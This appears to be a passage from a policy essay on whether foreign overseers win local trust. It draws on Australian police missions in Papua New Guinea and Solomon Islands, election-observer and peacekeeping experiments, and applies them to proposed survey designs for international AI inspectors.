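Under the Enhanced Cooperation Program (ECP), Australia sent police and officials to Papua New Guinea to work on crime, public finance and administration. The two governments discussed the programme in 2003 and signed the agreement in June 2004, and Papua New Guinea's parliament passed it into law the next month. More than 150 Australian officers had served there since late 2004, according to RNZ's *PNG Supreme Court cancels immunity of Australian police* (2005).

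Accounts differ on how freely Papua New Guinea agreed to the programme. *PNG court ruling a setback for Canberra's neo-colonialism* (Dixon, 2005), a hostile article in a left-wing newspaper, says that Australia threatened to cut aid to the country. In *Sir Rabbie speaks out on ECP* (2005), Rabbie Namaliu, the minister who negotiated the programme, rejected the opposite charge from Australian commentators that people in Papua New Guinea had conspired to wreck it.

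The table compares the terms for foreign police in the two countries.

| Subject | Solomon Islands | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Australia, New Zealand and 13 Pacific island countries | Australia |
| Command | Their own commanders | The national police commissioner and an Australian head |
| Lawsuits over official acts | Barred | Barred |
| Crimes linked to official duties | Local prosecution only if the country leading the mission consents | Australia has the first right to prosecute |
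| Most other crimes | The officer's home country can take over the case | A joint committee decides, and both governments must agree |

### The Wenge ruling

Luther Wenge, the governor of Morobe province, had told parliament that the law was illegal, and he complained that the government pushed it through with little debate. According to *Hats off to Wenge and company*, an article in the newspaper The National praising his court cases, he had already persuaded the Supreme Court that the country's value added tax was unconstitutional.

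Papua New Guinea's constitution lets a provincial government ask the Supreme Court whether a law is valid before anyone has suffered harm from it. The attorney-general's lawyer argued that the questions were hypothetical. The judges disagreed, partly because the Australians were already at work.

In *Special Reference Pursuant to Constitution Section 19* (2005), the Supreme Court of Papua New Guinea accepted that parliament could give police powers to people outside the national force. It also allowed Australia to discipline its own officers. The five judges did not object to foreigners policing the country as such, but they found four faults in the terms:

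- The Australians took orders from their own head, who answered to the police commissioner in Australia. This undermined the national commissioner's control of police work.
- Parliament had given the officers powers that could restrict people's rights, such as searching homes, without following the steps the constitution requires. A law of this kind must state its purpose, name the rights it restricts and pass by an absolute majority.
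- A joint committee of the two governments had a say in whether to prosecute Australians, although the constitution protects police and prosecutors from such interference.
- The ban on lawsuits over official acts prevented people from asking a court to enforce their constitutional rights.

The court ruled on 13 May 2005. A leaked cable from the US Embassy in Canberra, *Australia Pulls Police from PNG* (2005), reports that Australia decided three days later to withdraw its police and would not send them back without legal immunity. In June, Namaliu was still discussing the programme's future with Australia and described only the policing part as suspended.

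Immunity was decisive because Australia insisted on it and the constitution did not allow it in this form. Parliament could have fixed the other main faults more easily by passing the police powers again in the proper way and clarifying who gave the orders.

### Why immunity causes resentment

Australia had reason to insist on legal protection for its officers. An officer who arrests a powerful person may face a false charge or a ruinous lawsuit in revenge, and few would volunteer for a mission without some protection. But this protection leaves a citizen injured by a foreign officer with fewer remedies than one injured by a local officer, and it makes the foreign officer appear to be above the law.

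This complaint arose in Solomon Islands as well. In October 2007 the foreign minister, Patterson Oti, compared the privileges of RAMSI officials to those of diplomats and called this an example of "two laws at work" (RNZ's *Solomon Islands says review of act which RAMSI operates will strengthen partnership* (2007)). He wanted to correct such discrepancies without ending the mission.

In its *Opening Statement* (2008) to the parliamentary inquiry, the Pacific Islands Forum's secretariat replied that Solomon Islands could prosecute an officer if the officer's home country could not or would not act. That is a fair reading of the rule on off-duty crimes, but it is doubtful for official acts, because the 2003 act forbids prosecuting those unless the country leading the mission expressly consents.

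The judges in the Papua New Guinea case said that parliament may abolish particular grounds for suing but may not close the courts to constitutional claims. This suggests a compromise in which the host country protects individual officers but lets people sue the organisation that employs them. An AI company that lost a trade secret during an inspection would probably prefer to sue the organisation, which could afford damages that an inspector could not.

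### Whether the two missions can be compared

The immunity in Solomon Islands was at least as broad as the one in Papua New Guinea, yet it survived. One reason is that people who might have challenged it held back. A gun owner wrote to the parliamentary inquiry that he considered four sections of the 2003 act unconstitutional, although the immunity section was not among them. His letter, *Inquiry into the Facilitation of International Assistance Notice*, says he decided not to sue because "we all needed RAMSI in 2003".

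Papua New Guinea was not recovering from a civil conflict in its capital, so Wenge had less reason for such restraint. This is probably the most important difference between the two cases, but the courts also mattered. In 2016 the same Supreme Court ruled against Australia's detention centre for asylum seekers on Manus Island, the second time it had found an arrangement with Australia unconstitutional, according to Devpolicy Blog's *PNG Supreme Court ruling on Manus Island detention centre* (2016). A court so willing to overrule its government might have stopped the police mission even if most people had wanted it.

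The ECP has no equivalent of the People's Survey, so public opinion of the mission in Papua New Guinea is unclear. The evidence of acceptance in Solomon Islands therefore comes mostly from the public, while the evidence of rejection in Papua New Guinea comes from a governor and five judges.

RAMSI also had a wider mix of staff. About a fifth of its police came from 13 Pacific island countries, according to the Australian National University's *The RAMSI Legacy for Policing in the Pacific Region*. An article written from a police perspective and published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that many of these officers could speak the local pidgin, which narrowed the gap between local and foreign police. That seems likely, but their presence did not put RAMSI under regional control. Fraenkel, who led an independent review of RAMSI, told the Solomon Times that Pacific island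 nations had little part in strategy, much of which Australian officials decided in Canberra.

### Doing the work or teaching it

RAMSI also placed foreign advisers in the finance ministry, the courts and other public offices. At first, many did the work themselves. Devpolicy Blog's *RAMSI* (2013), a set of reflections on the mission's tenth anniversary, reports that the mission's legal advisers in the Public Solicitor's Office earned about 13 times as much as their local colleagues, who often resented the pay gap.

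Fraenkel concludes that the RAMSI years "fostered a sense of dependency and demoralization", especially in the police and to some extent among senior civil servants. Foreign officials set up new financial systems but had patchy success preparing Solomon Islanders to run them. Advisers who stayed for years, held regular posts and learned the local language tended to achieve more than short-term consultants, who took up much of the money.

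According to RNZ's *RAMSI review notes flawed impact* (2014), RAMSI was seen to have restored law and order, its first aim, but its overall effects were mixed. It is hard to tell how much of the dependency RAMSI caused, because the police and the public finances were in trouble before it arrived. It may not have caused some of their later weaknesses.

The Forum secretariat told the parliamentary inquiry that RAMSI's second annual performance report showed progress in every area of its mandate. But Fraenkel said that RAMSI's own staff had met many of the targets in the ministries (Solomon Times). Counting audited accounts or collected taxes does not show whether local officials could have done the work alone.

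A better reply is that RAMSI changed its methods. A RAMSI official interviewed in RNZ's *Solomons government watchdogs in good shape* said that foreigners at first sat at ministry desks and provided services themselves, but that aid programmes now focused on building local capacity. The Lowy Institute article describes the same shift in the police, from "doing" to "supporting". Critics can fairly ask why the change took so long, since more than two-thirds of people surveyed in 2006 already preferred trained Solomon Islanders to RAMSI.

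In 2003 there was a case for foreign police doing the work themselves at first in Solomon Islands, because the government was short of money and the local police had taken sides. A country without AI experts would be in a similar position when it first invited foreign inspectors. It could ask for a schedule under which its own staff ran a growing share of the tests, and foreigners repeated a sample to check the results. Reports to its parliament would then need to record who ran each test, as well as the number of tests.

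## Experiments on whether foreign overseers are trusted

Most Solomon Islanders supported RAMSI, but no survey could show how much support an equally well-funded local force would have had. Kosovo's court raises the same difficulty. Its founders excluded local judges because of threats to witnesses, and those threats could lower trust in a court of any nationality. In *Individual Peace*, Nomikos explains that peacekeepers usually patrol places where ethnic groups already cooperate badly, so a simple comparison with calmer places would make the patrols look useless or even harmful.

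### How random assignment helps

Suppose a country is about to host AI inspectors and a researcher interviews 2,000 of its citizens. She tosses a coin before each interview. If it lands heads, she describes a team of inspectors, most of them from that country, who will examine a data centre. If it lands tails, she gives the same description but says most of the inspectors are foreign. The coin toss doesn't depend on whether someone is a nationalist, works for the company or distrusts the government, so both groups should contain about the same share of each.

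If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second say the inspection should go ahead, the inspectors' nationality probably explains the difference. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points.

An experiment on trust in foreign overseers has to use descriptions that differ only in whether the overseers are foreign. In the Guatemalan experiment, people who read about CICIG instead of unnamed investigators may have been responding to its famous customs case rather than to its foreign staff.

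### Election observers in Tunisia

Like AI inspectors, election observers come by invitation, examine something politically sensitive and publish what they find. They cannot overturn a result, however, so people may accept them more easily than inspectors who can delay a product.

Bush and Prather (2018), in *Who's There?*, tested how much the origin of election observers matters. They ran their experiment in the two weeks after Tunisia's presidential runoff of 21 December 2014, which Beji Caid Essebsi won with 56% of the vote. Interviewers questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,107 people and rolled dice to put each person in one of six groups. Five groups heard that observers had monitored the election at the government's invitation, had watched the voting and counting around the country, and planned to report any fraud. Only the observers' origin differed between these groups: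 the African Union, the Arab League, the EU, Tunisia or the United States. The sixth group heard nothing about observers.

Everyone then said whether they trusted the result and whether it reflected the will of the people. All five kinds of observer had really been in Tunisia and had broadly agreed that the election was sound despite some flaws, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect different verdicts. Of those who heard about observers, 79% could later recall where the observers came from, so most had paid attention.

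On average, hearing about observers made no difference to trust in the election. The table gives odds calculated from Bush and Prather's statistical models, which adjust for age, vote and several other characteristics. A figure of 1 means no difference.

| Observers from | Odds of a more favourable view of the election, compared with hearing nothing | Odds of seeming capable, compared with American observers | Odds of seeming biased, compared with American observers |
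|---|---|---|---|
| Arab League | 1.65 | 2.10 | 0.59 |
| European Union | 0.98 | 1.62 | 0.81 |
| Tunisia | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| United States | 0.84 | 1 | 1 |
| African Union | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.50 |

Only the Arab League's observers seem to have increased trust. Of the people who heard nothing about observers, 75% gave both favourable answers. The estimated change in odds from hearing about Arab League observers would raise that share to about 83%. The estimate is imprecise because each group had only about 185 people. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 89%, which just includes the 75% expected if the observers had no effect. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the observers made no difference, is 0.069.

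The evidence is stronger that the Arab League did better than the African Union (p = 0.004) and the United States (p = 0.019). Both differences remain significant at the 0.05 level after correcting for the number of comparisons. The Arab League's lead over the EU and Tunisian observers is less certain.

Most of the effect came from people who had not voted for Essebsi. His supporters already trusted the election almost unanimously, so observers could not raise their trust much. If people respond to AI inspectors in the same way, the inspectors' origin will matter more to those who suspect the company of hiding something than to those who already trust it.

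### Capable and neutral in local eyes

Bush and Prather predicted that observers would reassure people only if they seemed both able to detect fraud and willing to report it whoever benefited. Observers who can't detect fraud, or who favour the government, won't deter it, so a government that plans to cheat can safely invite them.

Tunisians rated the Arab League's observers well on both capability and neutrality. They were more likely to consider these observers capable than those from the United States, Tunisia or the African Union. They saw the African Union's observers as relatively neutral but not especially capable, and hearing about them did not raise trust. Hearing about the EU's observers did not raise trust either, although they seemed about as capable as the Arab League's. Perceived capability and neutrality can't fully explain that result.

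Bush and Prather calculate that the belief that observers were both capable and unbiased accounts for about two-fifths of the Arab League's advantage over the others. This evidence is only correlational, because they could randomly assign the observers' origin but not people's opinions of them. Someone who already trusted the election may have thought better of whoever observed it.

Popularity does not explain the result. In an earlier round of the survey, 80% of people viewed the EU favourably and 72% viewed Tunisian civic organisations favourably, compared with 63% for Arab states and 62% for the United States. In a separate survey in 2013, 19% said they had confidence in the Arab League itself. An inspectorate that recruited from the countries its hosts liked best could therefore choose the wrong people.

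Bush and Prather suggest that Tunisians thought the Arab League's observers understood the country's language, religion and history, and that wealthy Gulf states could pay for their work. They did not ask people why observers seemed capable, so this is an informed guess. They attribute the League's neutrality to disagreement among its members. Saudi Arabia supported secular parties in the region, Qatar supported Islamist ones, and Kuwait and Oman took neither side. If so, an AI inspectorate with staff from countries with competing interests in AI might seem fairer than one with staff only from countries with no interest in it.

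Tunisia's own observers did not raise confidence in the election, and Tunisians thought them less capable than the Arab League's observers. This is evidence against the idea that national staff bring trust. Bush and Prather had expected people to suspect the Tunisian observers of bias, because citizens have a stake in who governs them and some of the observers belonged to political parties. People might also suspect national AI inspectors of bias if they thought the inspectors wanted jobs at the company or were protecting a national champion.

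But the interviewers didn't name a particular Tunisian organisation, and a respected one might have done better. They also didn't describe a joint mission of Tunisians and foreigners, so the experiment can't show whether a mixed team would combine its members' strengths or face the doubts people have about each group.

Specialists in election observation rate the Arab League much lower than Tunisians did. A study that Bush and Prather cite found that its missions were small, lasted only a few days and followed no standard method. The observers who reassured people most were probably not the most likely to catch fraud. A government that wanted public acceptance without much scrutiny could invite AI inspectors who seemed trustworthy but lacked the skill or time to find anything.

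### The United States and Georgia

Bush and Prather extended the work in their book *Monitors and Meddlers*, which draws on ten surveys in Tunisia, Georgia and the United States between 2014 and 2020. Each country's surveys had at least 1,000 respondents. In the chapter on monitoring, they report that telling people international monitors were present did not by itself raise trust in any of the three countries.

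The monitors' identity mattered. *Intervener Identity* (Bush and Prather, 2022) reports that monitors whom people considered capable and unbiased increased trust in Tunisia and the United States. In Georgia, they did so only among people who were uncertain about the election, a group that was unusually small there.

In a review of the book in *Roundtable Review 16-30* (Weeks, Daxecker and colleagues, 2025), Inken von Borzyskowski describes the effect of high-quality observers as strongly significant in the United States in 2016 and in Tunisia, but only weakly significant in the United States in 2020. For Tunisia, this is a stronger claim than the p-value of 0.069 in the 2018 article supports, although the book may have used a different comparison. She points out that the Tunisian result also depends on counting the Arab League as a high-quality observer because Tunisians regarded it as one.

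The American results are somewhat encouraging for an AI inspectorate, because even in a powerful country with a long democratic history, some people trusted an election more after learning that outsiders they respected were watching it. But the reviewer Ursula Daxecker notes that few Americans knew that international monitors existed or what they did. Telling people about a harmless visit is also an easier test of trust than telling them that foreigners have stopped an American product from going on sale.

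Observers' reports can also change opinions. Bush and Prather's *The Promise and Limits of Election Observers in Building Election Credibility* found that, after Tunisia's first democratic parliamentary election, the opinions of people who heard positive statements from observers differed slightly but significantly from those of people who heard negative ones. In two of the book's five experiments on reports, critical reports clearly reduced trust. They probably did so in two more, and there were signs of a backlash in Georgia.

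Critical reports mostly affected voters whose candidate had lost. In Tunisia in 2014 and the United States in 2016 and 2020, the reports lowered trust among these voters but did not change the minds of the winners' supporters (as Weeks and colleagues recount). Voters can't be randomly assigned to support a winner or a loser, so other differences between the two groups could explain why they responded differently.

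A critical report on an AI company might divide people in a similar way, with the company's critics believing the inspectors and its admirers dismissing them. The inspectors' origin might then matter more than it did in Tunisia, because admirers would be looking for a reason to reject the report. The book doesn't settle this. One gap von Borzyskowski identifies is that Bush and Prather did not compare the effects of critical reports from different groups of observers.

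### UN and French patrols in Mali

Nomikos studied what people did as well as what they said. In February and March 2016 he recruited 512 non-Tuareg Malians in rural neighbourhoods of the capital, Bamako, to play a game for real money. Each played with a Tuareg partner. The Tuareg are an ethnic minority, and some Tuareg groups want a separate state.

Each player received 1,000 West African francs (about $1.72), roughly a day's wage. The player saw a picture of the partner and decided how much to send him. The organisers doubled whatever the player sent, and the partner could return some of it or keep it all. Someone who sent 600 francs, for example, would make a profit only if the partner returned more than 600 of the 1,200 he received. Nomikos had programmed the partner's replies in advance.

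One group played without enforcement. The second heard that two UN peacekeepers in another room would check both players' contributions and impose a 500-franc fine on anyone who sent too little. The third heard the same about two French officers.

| Enforcement | Average sent | Change from no enforcement | Average return the player expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 601 francs | – | – |
| UN | 797 francs | +196 (33%) | 556 francs |
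| French | 631 francs | +30 (5%) | 452 francs |

The UN officers made people considerably more willing to risk money on a stranger from another group. The French officers had no clear effect, although they threatened the same fine. Nomikos explains that many Malians believed France favoured the Tuareg, as it had during the colonial period, and would not punish a Tuareg who cheated. French air strikes since 2013 had also damaged France's reputation. In follow-up interviews, people mainly attributed the difference to the UN's impartiality.

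The amounts sent are stronger evidence than the players' stated expectations. Players expected to get back 104 francs more under the UN than under France (p = 0.052), but they had also sent more. Nomikos therefore calculated the share of the available money each player expected back, and reports averages of 51% under the UN and 42% under France (p = 0.069). Dividing the average expected return by the average amount available gives 35% and 36%. The first method gives someone who sent 100 francs as much weight as someone who sent 1,000, so the two methods can differ, but a result that depends on the choice of method is fragile.

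Under both patrols, players on average expected to lose money by sending it, so hope of profit was not their only reason. Some may have been generous, but random assignment should have spread generous people evenly across the groups. Others may have sent money to avoid a fine, but that doesn't easily explain the gap between the patrols, because anyone who thought the French favoured the Tuareg had more reason to fear a French fine.

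The UN's effect appeared only among people with little trust in the Tuareg or in politicians. It was also stronger among people who had dealt with UN peacekeepers. Contact may build trust, or people who already liked the UN may have been more willing to talk to its staff.

Nomikos then ran a survey experiment between July and December 2017 about a dispute over land, a common source of conflict in Mali. Some people read that two UN peacekeepers had discovered the dispute, others that two French peacekeepers had, and the rest read only about the dispute. People who read about the UN peacekeepers thought violence less likely than those who read only about the dispute, but people who read about the French did not.

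The Mali experiments can't quite show that multinational teams seem fairer than teams from a single country, because the single country was France, Mali's former colonial ruler. Nomikos argues that the legacy of colonialism is the main influence on whether outsiders seem impartial. Telling another group about officers from a country with no history in Mali would have separated the two explanations. If people had trusted those officers as much as the UN's, the lack of a colonial past would matter more than the mix of nationalities.

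The game also had no group with Malian officers, so it can't show whether people prefer the UN to their own police. No Tuareg took part either, and they might have seen the French as fair and the UN as biased, much as Serbs and Albanians in Kosovo judged the same court differently.

The results suggest that a first AI inspection may have little effect on trust if the team comes from one powerful country with a record of intervening in the host's affairs, even if it follows the same rules as everyone else. Moving the same people to an international organisation might help, but Nomikos's experiments don't show that it would, because he compared organisations, not individuals.

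### What politicians add

People in an experiment usually hear one description and answer within minutes, but in real life they also hear from politicians. Before the 2020 US presidential election, researchers showed about 3,500 Americans an adapted news article and randomly varied which politician endorsed election observers. Democrats and independents were much less likely to support the observers if Donald Trump endorsed them. Joe Biden's endorsement raised support among Democrats but lowered it among Republicans.

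The observers' task was the same in each version, so people were partly judging the observers by who their political allies were. Political Violence at a Glance's *Democracy in Crisis* similarly concludes that many American voters like the idea of election monitors but also regard them as a tool the other party could use to win office.

*Blaming the Refs*, a working paper on election observation, describes how leaders accused of misconduct attack observers' credibility, question their motives and quote more favorable verdicts from friendly observers. President Morales of Guatemala similarly accused CICIG of illegal acts. An experiment in which participants read a single neutral description leaves out such attacks, so it could overstate how acceptable foreign inspectors would be after months of criticism.

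The error could also go the other way. Daxecker, cited in Weeks and colleagues, suggests that opposition parties may pass on observers' findings and shape how voters understand them. A popular politician who defended the inspectors might increase their acceptance more than any change in staffing would. In a country as divided as the United States, however, an endorsement from one party could lose the inspectors the other party's support.

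### Testing the nationality of AI inspectors

None of these experiments concerned AI. People are familiar with the dangers of election fraud and ethnic violence, but many have no settled view of what an AI inspector does or how to recognise a good one. They might judge AI inspectors even more by nationality, or they might care mainly about whether the inspectors understand the technology.

A survey would need separate questions about an international agreement on AI, the inspectors' right to enter and the inspectors' nationality, because support for the agreement would not show whether people trust foreign inspectors. Someone might want every country to obey the same limits but want their own officials to enforce them at home, as Trager and colleagues propose. Another person might oppose any treaty but welcome a few foreign specialists hired by their government.

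A direct test could have respondents read about an inspectorate that had examined an advanced model at a company in their country. The inspectorate would have the same powers and budget in every version, but half the respondents would read that most of the inspectors were nationals and half that most were foreigners. Within each half, some would read that the inspectors had approved the model and others that they had delayed its release. Comparing the four groups would address the gap that von Borzyskowski identified by showing whether people mind foreign inspectors more when the news is bad.

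If about half of people accept the inspectorate, detecting a five-point difference between national and foreign teams would take about 3,100 respondents in total. Detecting an effect of nationality that is five points larger after a delay than after an approval would take about 12,500. Groups as small as those in Tunisia are only large enough to detect differences of about 13 points or more. These figures all assume the usual standard of an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the 5% significance level.

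Later versions could vary who employs the foreigners, which countries they come from and whether they have a decisive vote. The voting rule needs a plain explanation, such as "the company cannot release the model unless at least one foreign inspector agrees". Another version could add a statement from a party leader for or against the inspectors, to test whether any advantage for one type of team persists when politicians attack it.

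The United States, Britain and China would be good places to run the test, because all three would probably host inspections but their citizens have different reasons to object. British respondents might think of the inspectors as partners of their country's own AI institute, while American or Chinese respondents might think first of a rival learning national secrets. The test should therefore name the inspectors' countries, since people who read only "foreign" will imagine inspectors from different countries.

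Even a good public survey would leave out the people who decide whether foreign overseers can work in a country. Five judges ended much of the Australian police mission in Papua New Guinea, and CICIG closed although most Guatemalans trusted it. Researchers could show similar descriptions to legislators, retired judges, officials and security managers at AI companies. There are too few of these people to form groups of a thousand, but each could choose between several pairs of invented inspectorates whose features vary at random. Two hundred respondents making six choices each would give 1,200 choices, though these would be less informative than one choice from each of 1,200 people. The answers would be hypothetical, and an official who approves of foreign inspectors in a confidential survey might oppose them once a company or a newspaper complained.
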